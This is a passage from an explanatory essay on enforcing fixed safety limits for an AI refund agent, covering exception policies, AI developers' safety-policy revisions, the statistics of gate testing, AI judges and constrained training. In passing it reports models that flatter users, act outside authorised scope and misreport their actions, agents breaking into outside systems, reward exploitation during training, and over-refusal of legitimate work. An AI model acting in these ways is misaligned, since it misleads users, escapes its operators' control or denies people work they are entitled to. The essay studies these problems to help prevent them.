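This is reasonable for bookings and review ratings, because a small decline in one may be worth a large gain in the other. The figures also don't show that the 20 approved experiments did harm, since some flagged declines may have been trivial or due to chance. But a retailer that approved four out of five versions over its safety limit wouldn't really have a limit, and its developers would learn to submit such versions with a good argument.

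A gate with no exceptions can keep a bad version in service. Suppose a new kind of fraud pushes the running agent's violation rate to 0.9%, and a colleague has a repaired version at 0.6%. The repaired version fails the gate, even though releasing it would prevent 30 violations in every 10,000 requests. The owner can decide in advance how to handle such a case. One rule would let a version over the limit replace a worse one for two weeks. Another would have employees handle all refunds until a version passed.

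The person who grants an exception should also not be the one who gains from it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the company's rules for catastrophic risks from its models, the chief executive and a designated officer normally approve the company's risk reports and the decisions that follow from them. If a major part of the company's case for going ahead is that other developers' models already pose a similar risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report too. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and have a choice of recipients.

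The retailer doesn't need a trust, but the owner of its limit could require a second signature, an end date and a written reason for each exception. If exceptions build up quickly, either the limit is too strict or the owner grants them too easily, and the written reasons should help show which.

### Changing the limit

Raising the limit whenever an attractive version exceeds it amounts to granting that version an exception. It is safer for the owner to review the limit on fixed dates, before anyone knows which versions will benefit, and to record what changed and why.

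Anthropic's safety policy is a useful example because the company publishes its revisions. The chief executive and the designated officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic's online log (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) also includes the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare the result with the promise.

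A limit can also loosen without anyone changing its headline number, and the log records two examples. The first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic completed one round three days late, and the next policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote about whom that standard had to keep out. The footnote had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment widened it to sophisticated insiders generally.

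Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic made one after missing the old requirement and the other just before the old wording would have applied. Revisions made at such times deserve the most scrutiny, and outsiders can examine these two only because Anthropic recorded them.

### What companies did when a limit became costly

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' subjective doubts. It withdrew the update within days and later described the launch as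 "the wrong call".

OpenAI already had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, so the update could pass them all and still do damage. The mistake was therefore in deciding what counts as a violation, and a stricter threshold on any existing test would not have helped.

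Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when user tests looked good. Those impressions can stop a version that passes the measured limits but can't rescue one that fails them. This makes sense for harms that nobody has learned to measure yet. It is also harder for developers, because they can check a version's violation rate before they submit it but can't check whether it will make a tester uneasy.

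About 17 months later, OpenAI did hold back a model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

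Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the model's progress on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised actions. In a weighted score, the gain in persistence might have outweighed the loss in safety, but OpenAI paused the release. That is consistent with a fixed constraint, but Jain also said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and none of these reports gives a number for the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the limit before it saw the results.

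Customers also can't tell whether the limit has moved since. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The article describes better documents and spreadsheets and a lower cost, but gives no results for scope or authorisation. The new model may well have fixed the problem, and customers could check if the company published the limit and a test result.

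It is also unclear why OpenAI stopped this model and not the GPT-4o update. In 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question, which made the objection harder to dismiss. It was under scrutiny, too, after its agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, so a release that went wrong would have done it more harm.

Anthropic had made a more explicit promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

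Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve some safeguards for the most capable models, such as protection against the most skilled state hackers.

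Anthropic says in the policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, in which case it must match them. The limit therefore depends on what competitors do and on how Anthropic judges them.

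In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He also credits it with honesty, since it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the missing safeguards for future models so that they would be easy to meet. It says it considered this but rejected it because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

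Whether competition is a good reason to loosen a limit depends on the kind of harm. A catastrophe caused by another developer's model would affect everyone, so one company's restraint may achieve little. But the retailer's limit protects its own customers from its own agent. A rival shop's leaks of addresses don't make the retailer's leaks any less harmful, though the retailer may lose sales to a rival whose agent is faster and less careful. An owner who wants to loosen the limit because of competition should say that sales are the reason.

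More generally, an owner can't enforce a limit if the available tests don't show which side of it a version is on. Anthropic says that in such cases it added the safeguards as a precaution. The retailer could likewise treat an unclear result as a failure, as long as it accepts that some good versions will have to wait.

Later in the year Anthropic slowed down, though no rule required it to. In April 2026 it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for developing AI slowly enough to do so safely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training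 of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models could help with research on their successors.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. A company can clearly be cautious without a fixed limit, then, but its employees and customers have a harder time predicting when. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. Anyone planning around the next model has to wait for that judgement.

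## Testing whether a version meets the limit

A team can only estimate a version's true violation rate. It runs the version a few hundred or a few thousand times, counts the violations, and infers whether the rate over all future requests is at most 0.5%. Chance affects the count, so some versions under the limit will fail the gate, and some over it will pass, which is called a *false pass*.

### What a clean test shows

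If a version has a true violation rate of p and its runs are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, 100 runs produce no violations 37% of the time. A team that sees no violations in 100 runs has therefore learned little, because a version with twice the permitted rate would often give the same result.

For a clean test to count as evidence, a version at the limit has to be unlikely to produce one. The usual standard is a chance of at most 5%:

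(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n runs contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate p is about 3/n. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models.

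| Limit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row, 5 in 10,000, is the separate limit on leaks. It is also each component's share when ten components divide the 0.5% equally.

Common practice falls well short of these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running an agent 10 to 50 times on a task and requiring success every time if the task is safety-critical. Fifty clean runs only put the violation rate below 5.8%, and version C, at 2%, would pass 36% of the time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires a 100% pass rate on safety rules but runs each case only three to five times. With 20 cases and five runs each, C would still pass 13% of the time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that many teams require catastrophic errors to stay below 0.1% on high-risk scenarios. Fifty runs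 are too few to show that a version meets that limit.

Even larger public benchmarks can be too small. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, and Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers 59% of the time. A clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, just too high for the retailer. Kaur concludes that clean tests are good evidence about common harms but not rare ones. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) mentions unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, which no ordinary test will reveal. For harms that rare, the retailer needs another safeguard, such as payment software that refuses any refund above the order's value.

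### Room for good versions to pass

A gate that requires 598 clean runs rejects bad versions, but it also rejects most good ones. Version B, whose true rate is 0.4%, fails 91% of the time. Even Version A, whose true rate is a fifth of the limit, fails 45% of the time. Colleagues can't make decisions on their own if the gate rejects most of their acceptable work by chance.

The team can fix this by running a longer test that allows some violations. They use the number of violations to calculate an upper bound on the true violation rate, and pass the version if the bound is at most 0.5%. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true rate at which that many violations or fewer would occur at least 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that such a bound falls below the true rate no more often than the chosen error rate. In each row below, a version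 exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 55% | 9% |
| 2,110 | 5 | 98% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 38 | Almost 100% | 42% |
| 30,000 | 129 | Almost 100% | 81% |

B's typical result in 10,000 runs is 40 violations, which fails because the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.52%. At 10 cents a run, the longest test costs $3,000. If a dozen people each submit one version a week, testing costs up to $36,000 a week.

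Testing B takes many runs because it is only 0.1 points below the limit. Halving that distance would roughly quadruple the number of runs needed. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports the same effect in a related problem, certifying which of several actions best helps an agent recover from a failure. There, 128 runs per action were enough 98% of the time when the best action's success rate was 40 points higher than the next, but even 512 were almost never enough when the lead was 6 points. Room under the limit therefore has a value that the published exchange rate leaves out, because a change that takes the agent from 0.1% to 0.4% means everyone needs more runs for every later test.

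A team could instead pass any version with at most 50 violations in 10,000 runs. B would then pass 95% of the time, but about half of the versions exactly at the limit would also pass, as would 11% of those with a true violation rate of 0.6%. That may be acceptable for forbidden payments of a few dollars. For leaks, the owner of the limit will probably want good evidence that a version meets the limit before it passes.

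*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, adds "inconclusive" as a third verdict alongside pass and fail. In its example, the agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower bound on its success rate is 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive. The retailer could do the same with 10,000 runs by passing a version with up to 38 violations, failing it with 63 or more, and collecting more runs if the count falls in between. It would have to fix the number of extra rounds beforehand and tighten the threshold to match, because each round gives a version over the limit another chance to pass.

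The share of approved versions that are over the limit depends on what people submit, so it can be well above 5% even when the test meets the 5% standard. If half of the submissions are like B and half are just over the limit, a test that requires 598 clean runs passes 9% of the first group and 5% of the second, so about 35% of the versions that pass are over the limit. With 30,000 runs, the share falls to about 5%.

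The standard can also be something other than 5%. Kaur derives it from how bad each of the two errors would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test that finds no harm has to shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, this takes 915 trials without harm.

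### What counts as a run

The formulas assume independent runs, but teams often run the same request several times or write many requests from one template. An agent that handles a request safely once will probably do so again, so the tenth repeat adds less information than a new request. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per group of similar requests and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten runs per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 598 runs are worth about 315. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping when it matters.

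Companies don't always report enough to make the correction. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an early model, that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted only the prompts, so readers can't work out the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

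A clean test also doesn't show how a version will handle requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found the prompts three to three and a half times as similar to each other as to the messages. Most of the messages were ordinary requests, so the prompts may still resemble real attacks. The retailer can check more directly whether its test resembles the requests it actually receives, because it has records of customer requests and known fraud attempts.

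### When many people submit versions

A published limit invites many people to submit versions, and each submission is another chance for a false pass. Suppose that 20 versions sit exactly at the limit, or so slightly above it that the arithmetic doesn't change, and that each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This is close to the worst case. A version at 1% would pass the test of 598 clean runs only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passed would be about 5%. False passes are therefore mostly versions just over the limit, and each does limited harm. But the team makes about 600 submissions a year. If 60 are just over the limit, about three will pass, and each can become the starting point for the next change.

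The team could restore the 5% standard for all 20 submissions together by allowing each one a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing. Each version would then need 1,196 clean runs instead of 598. For the gate to also pass B 80% of the time, each version would need about 63,000 runs, twice as many as before.

The team can use fewer runs by screening all 20 versions with a short test and giving a long, fresh test only to the version it wants to release. The fresh runs are needed because the winner's screening results understate its violation rate. If all 20 versions have a true rate of 0.5%, one that shows no violations in 598 runs has been lucky, and it will still commit violations on about 0.5% of new requests. Resubmitting an unchanged version until it passes relies on the same luck, so the gate should count all of that version's runs together.

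### Using the same test again

Luck does carry over if the team keeps using the same requests. Version C, for example, would commit about 200 violations on a fixed set of 10,000 requests. A colleague with no intention of gaming the test reads all 200 records and adds an instruction to prevent each violation. The revised version then commits no violations on the same set. If the instructions cover only those wordings, it will still commit violations on about 2% of new customers' requests.

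Even if the colleague never sees the records, people who submit version after version and keep whichever does best gradually select versions that suit those particular requests. Running the same requests more times won't expose the problem.

A *held-out set* avoids this because the gate uses separate requests that the agent's developers don't see. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such sets for public evaluations and control access to them, because any published test eventually loses its value. At the retailer, one person outside the development team could draw new requests from recent customer records, remove the personal data, and report only a pass or a fail.

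Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the hidden requests, so the retailer should also limit submissions, perhaps to one per person per week, and replace the set of requests after a fixed number of uses. These limits slow people down, since a colleague with three promising versions has to choose one and wait for the next slot. She once waited for the leader in a similar way, but now she knows when the slot will come and which rule will apply.

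*Agentic Behavior Engineering*, by contrast, recommends turning each failure in live use into a permanent test case. The retailer should do this too, so that old faults don't return unnoticed. But developers have already fixed these failures, so a clean result on them can't go into the 3/n formula. The retailer also needs a fresh set of cases to estimate the violation rate.

### Showing that a change is not much worse

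Many companies compare a change with the version already in use instead of setting an absolute limit. A simple comparison can mislead when failures are rare. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 failures of its mandatory safety standard in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under another. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from a failure rate 0.6 percentage points lower under the first set-up to one 15.7 points higher, so the data couldn't rule out a large loss of safety.

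A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is worse by at least a stated margin, and the change passes only if the data contradict that assumption. A small test then tends to fail the change, whereas an ordinary comparison would have found nothing wrong. Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrail metrics. Schultzberg and colleagues set out its full rule, which recommends releasing a change only if

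- at least one success metric is significantly better,
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior,
- no metric is significantly worse, and
- no check on the experiment itself fails, such as whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

Spotify divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of success metrics, because each extra metric is another chance for a useless change to look good. It doesn't do this for guardrails, because a change has to pass all of them, so adding more can't make a wrong release more likely. The 20 submitted versions needed a correction because a single lucky pass was enough to produce a wrong result.

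Guardrails cause the opposite error, rejecting good changes. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change and the metrics are independent, five guardrails all pass it only 33% of the time, and ten only 11%. To keep the overall rate of missed good changes at or below β, Schultzberg and colleagues design each test to miss at most β / (G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails and the 1 accounts for the success metrics. The checks for deterioration and quality require a small further adjustment. With ten guardrails and β at 20%, each test has to pass a good change about 98% of the time, which takes roughly 2.3 times as much data as passing it 80% of the time. The retailer would have the same problem if it set separate limits for leaks, forbidden payments and difficult requests. If the results were independent, a version with an 80% chance of meeting each limit would meet all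 three about half the time.

Non-inferiority tests also let the violation rate drift upward over successive versions. Suppose the retailer uses a margin of 0.2 points and compares each new version with the last one. Ten changes that each add 0.1 points are all within the margin, so even if every test is correct, the violation rate rises from 0.4% to 1.4%, nearly three times the permitted rate. If the retailer compares each version with the absolute limit, the first change brings the rate to the 0.5% limit and the second, at 0.6%, exceeds it. Comparing every version with one fixed reference version also works, as long as nobody updates the reference.

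Margins in published work are often too wide for a limit this low. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) treats a drop of more than 5 points as an unacceptable safety compromise, a threshold ten times the retailer's limit. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a gate with a 3-point margin for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Under one setting, the gate approved 30% to 44% of candidates that had become worse and held back 17% to 39% of those that hadn't changed.

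A narrow margin takes many runs to test. The retailer would need about 49,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that a version at 0.4% is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse than another at 0.4%. Comparing a single version with the limit takes about 30,000 runs for the same gap, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain. The comparison with the running version is still worth making when the test requests are harder than real ones, because the difference suggests which version is safer even though both measured rates are too high.

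Spotify designed its method for measures such as podcast minutes, which have no natural minimum, so it makes sense to compare a version with the current app. A violation rate, however, has a level that someone has judged acceptable.

### Whether the test measures safety

With enough runs, a team can measure a violation rate precisely and still be measuring the wrong thing. This is a particular danger when it borrows a public benchmark instead of testing against its own list of forbidden actions. The four agent-safety benchmarks on which Li and colleagues found no agreement in ranking (W = 0.10) produced some striking reversals. Higher scores are less safe:

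| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target.

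These differences can explain many of the reversals. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.00 on InjecAgent and 1.00 on AgentDojo, which is surprising because both tests concern planted instructions. Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability genuine because rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. A scoring problem in all the workplaces would produce the same pattern, though, so the scores of 1.00 deserve some caution.

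The W figure also has weaknesses. It covers only the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. GPT-5.4 tied for the best score on AgentHarm, where it was the judge. Each zero on InjecAgent comes from 50 cases, so its 95% interval extends to 7%, which is too wide to show that a model meets a limit of 0.5%.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a larger audit, reached a similar conclusion about rankings. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, and compared 18 of them on the three that most models completed. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe,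 so a model can score well because it is incompetent rather than cautious.

R-Judge had a more basic flaw. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so

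F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

The useless program's F1 score beats those of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A test that required an F1 score of 0.69 would therefore pass the program. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones, gives it 0.5, the same as guessing.

The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can mislead. Across all 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. Among the first seven, it was −0.64, which made it look as if developers had to choose between the two. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

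Scores did agree where two tests measured nearly the same thing. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm results correlated at 0.72 with resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), though the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. A public benchmark is therefore useful to the retailer to the extent that it tests for actions like the ones the retailer forbids, and none of these four benchmarks counts mistaken refunds.

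### Errors in counting violations

Some violations are easy to count. In one task in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, an agent must not issue a refund above the approval limit without a manager's approval. A program checks whether the agent's call to the payment tool requests a restricted refund, so no one has to interpret the call. The retailer can count most forbidden payments this way.

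A leak can take any wording, so teams often use a language model as the judge. When violations are rare, even small error rates in the judge can change whether a version passes. If a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean runs, then in 10,000 runs of version B it flags 36 of the 40 violations and about 50 clean runs. B then wrongly fails, because its measured rate is 0.86% instead of the true 0.4%. A judge that has no false alarms but misses one violation in five can pass a version that should fail, because it measures a true rate of 0.6% as 0.48%.

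The evidence gives no reason to expect AI judges' errors to be small enough to ignore. In their review of safety-critical uses, Clegg and colleagues report that these judges have low reliability on tasks that require expert knowledge, and that rewording the prompt can change their verdicts. The judges also have trouble detecting what is missing from a text. For example, a judge might flag that the agent gave out an address but not that it never asked who was calling. Clegg and colleagues suggest using several judges and sending a case to a person when the judges disagree.

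However, two judges' scores can correlate strongly even when the judges disagree about whether a version meets a fixed limit. In two of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, replacing the judge gave model scores with a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 with the originals. This is good evidence that the ranking of models would hold, but a fixed limit depends on the number of violations. A judge that counted twice as many violations in every model would correlate perfectly with the first judge, yet could put a version over the limit that the first judge had passed.

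People make mistakes too, though probably fewer. Human raters in *PresenceBench* disagreed on one of 360 safety ratings. Even that rate, 0.28%, is more than half of the retailer's limit.

The retailer can have people check every run the judge flags, which for B is only 86 in 10,000. Finding the violations the judge missed is harder, because they are scattered among the other 9,914 runs. If someone reads 1,000 of those and finds no violations, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged runs could still contain one, which could be enough to put B over the limit.

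## What tuning and training do to a fixed limit

So far the retailer has used its gate to judge finished versions of the agent. But those versions usually come from attempts to raise the score. A colleague rewrites the agent's instructions and keeps the wording that scores best, or a program does the same with thousands of wordings overnight. Training changes the model itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A limit that works well as a final check may be a poor target for this kind of search.

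### Keeping the limit fixed and moving the weight

A version with a violation rate of 30% fails the gate, and so does one with a rate of 3%. A person can see the progress by comparing the two rates, but a program that receives only a score of zero for each can't detect it and may discard the change that removed nine tenths of the violations.

The standard remedy is to keep the limit fixed and adjust a weight. In each round, the search or training run maximises

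success − λ × violation rate

where λ (lambda) is the number of completed tasks that one violation cancels out. It then measures the violation rate and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − d))

Here d is the limit and η sets the size of the steps. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the violation rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. The max keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward violations.

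Suppose the retailer trains the refund agent starting from version D, which has a 95% success rate and a 2.5% violation rate. In this invented case, the highest success rate that training can reach at a violation rate of v% is 95 − 2.5 × (2.5 − v)², so each further cut in violations lowers success by more than the last. For a given λ, training settles at v = 2.5 − 0.2λ. The table uses rates in percentage points, a limit of 0.5 and η = 4.

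| Round | λ | Violation rate | Task success | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 95.0% | 4 × 2.0 = 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.9% | 88.6% | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.58% | 85.8% | 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 |
| 4 | 9.92 | 0.516% | 85.2% | 4 × 0.016 = 0.064 |

Further rounds bring λ to 10, the violation rate to 0.5% and success to 85%. The final λ is also the shadow price of the limit. If the owner allowed ten more violations in 10,000 requests, the agent would complete about 98 more refunds, or roughly ten for each extra violation.

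The update rule reached a weight of 10 without anyone having to choose it. A fixed weight of 10 would have given the same result, but only for this model. If the next model's violation rate were one percentage point higher at every weight, a fixed weight of 10 would leave the rate at 1.5%, while the update rule would raise the weight to 15 and bring the rate back to 0.5%. Someone with authority had to retune the weight by hand when D first arrived, whereas the update rule adjusts it using only the published limit.

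The method is far older than language models. Safe RLHF, published in 2023, applied it to training chat models. One model learned from human comparisons to score an answer's helpfulness, another learned to score its harmfulness, and a weight that changed during training balanced the two. Ramirez and colleagues recommend the same approach in place of fixed penalties when a requirement is non-negotiable.

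The method can overshoot. If η were 6 instead of 4, λ would jump to 12 in the second round, and success would drop to 80.6% before recovering. The method also fails on some short lists of finished versions. Among A, B and the hypothetical E, which has 98% success and a violation rate of 1.1%, E ranks first when λ is below 28 and A ranks first when it is above. As a result, λ hovers around 28 and the choice keeps switching between A and E. Their violation rates average 0.5% over many rounds, so the limit holds on average, but E breaks it whenever it is chosen, and B never ranks first. For a list like this, the retailer should use the gate.

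Training also tends to finish right at the limit, where a version has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate's statistical test. The retailer should therefore train towards a number below the limit. In the example, aiming for 0.4% lowers the success rate by about one point, and the resulting version would pass the 30,000-run test 81% of the time.

### Vetoes in rubric-based training

In reinforcement learning, each attempt a model makes at a task earns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the attempt. A weighted sum of these criteria would have the same weakness as a weighted safety score.

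Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, therefore use a veto, in which failing a critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others. *CARE* (2026) writes such a rule as

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

where each s is 1 if the response passes a critical check and 0 if it fails. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, withholds credit even for a correct final answer if the response commits a listed error.

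Huang and colleagues found that their model exploited particular criteria early in training, collecting high rewards without improving. They examined the responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits by type and wrote a new rubric to counter them in the later stages. They report that training became more stable and could run longer. The finished model scored 5.2 points higher on average than the original across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. That gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

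*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar collapse in training to giving a fixed reward for each criterion. It proposes grouping the criteria by the phases of a procedure and rewarding a group only if the response meets all of them. A model then gets almost no reward for meeting one criterion in a phase it otherwise fails. But the group rewards are still added together, so success in one phase can offset failure in another.

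A veto on single attempts guides training more than a gate on whole versions. Training often samples several attempts at the same request and favours those that score above the group's average. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) samples eight. If one of the eight contains a violation and scores zero, training moves the model away from it. If all eight contain violations, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model also seldom gets the chance to learn from rare violations. If 0.5% of attempts contain a violation, about 96% of groups of eight contain none.

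The veto in *CARE* makes such tricks "categorically unprofitable", as the paper describes it, only within a single response. Training raises the average reward over many attempts, and each violation loses at most the reward for one completed task, as in scores that give no credit for a run with a violation. A retailer that trains with a veto therefore still has to check the violation rate against the limit.

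### When doing nothing scores best

Training that rewards only safety can push a model towards refusing every request. In a milder form, called *over-refusal*, the model turns down legitimate requests because they sound risky.

Loye and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained agents with a rubric covering tool choice, tool inputs, the final reply and helpfulness, and compared this method with simpler ones. In the table, risk is the average over four safety benchmarks, and utility is the score on a test of calling software functions correctly.

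| Model | Training | Average risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None added | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| | Preferred and rejected examples | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| | Reward from a safety classifier | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| | Reward from fixed rules | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| | Rubric | 28.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| | Rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The model with the lowest risk in the whole comparison, 6.9%, had broken down rather than become cautious, and could no longer call a function correctly. Such models repeated text or failed to issue calls in all three training runs the team tried. Anyone who looked only at the risk column would have picked that model. With the rubric, Qwen3-8B kept most of its utility and its risk fell by about 70%.

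Their rubric includes criteria they call non-negotiable, but breaking one lowers only the score for its own part of the rubric. The other three parts can still offset some of the loss, which a fixed constraint would not allow.

The remedy for over-refusal is a second fixed constraint that sets a minimum on useful work. The retailer might require a violation rate of at most 0.5% and task success of at least 75%. Version A, at 70%, would then fail, and B would pass. In training, the second constraint gets its own moving weight, which rises while success is below 75%. If both weights keep climbing, training probably can't meet both constraints, and the owner has to relax one or look for a better model.

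An agent can meet a minimum on overall success and still refuse too many legitimate requests. If 5% of refund requests are legitimate but look suspicious, an agent could refuse all of them and lose only five percentage points of overall success, so the retailer should set a separate minimum for these requests. In the AgentBoundary tests, a minimum of 50% on permitted tasks that looked risky would exclude GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and admit Kimi K3.

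Many safety tests can't detect the problem at all. Li and colleagues, in their survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, found that evaluation often covers safety alone. An exception is ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, which scores safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, lists the scores that typical behaviour receives:

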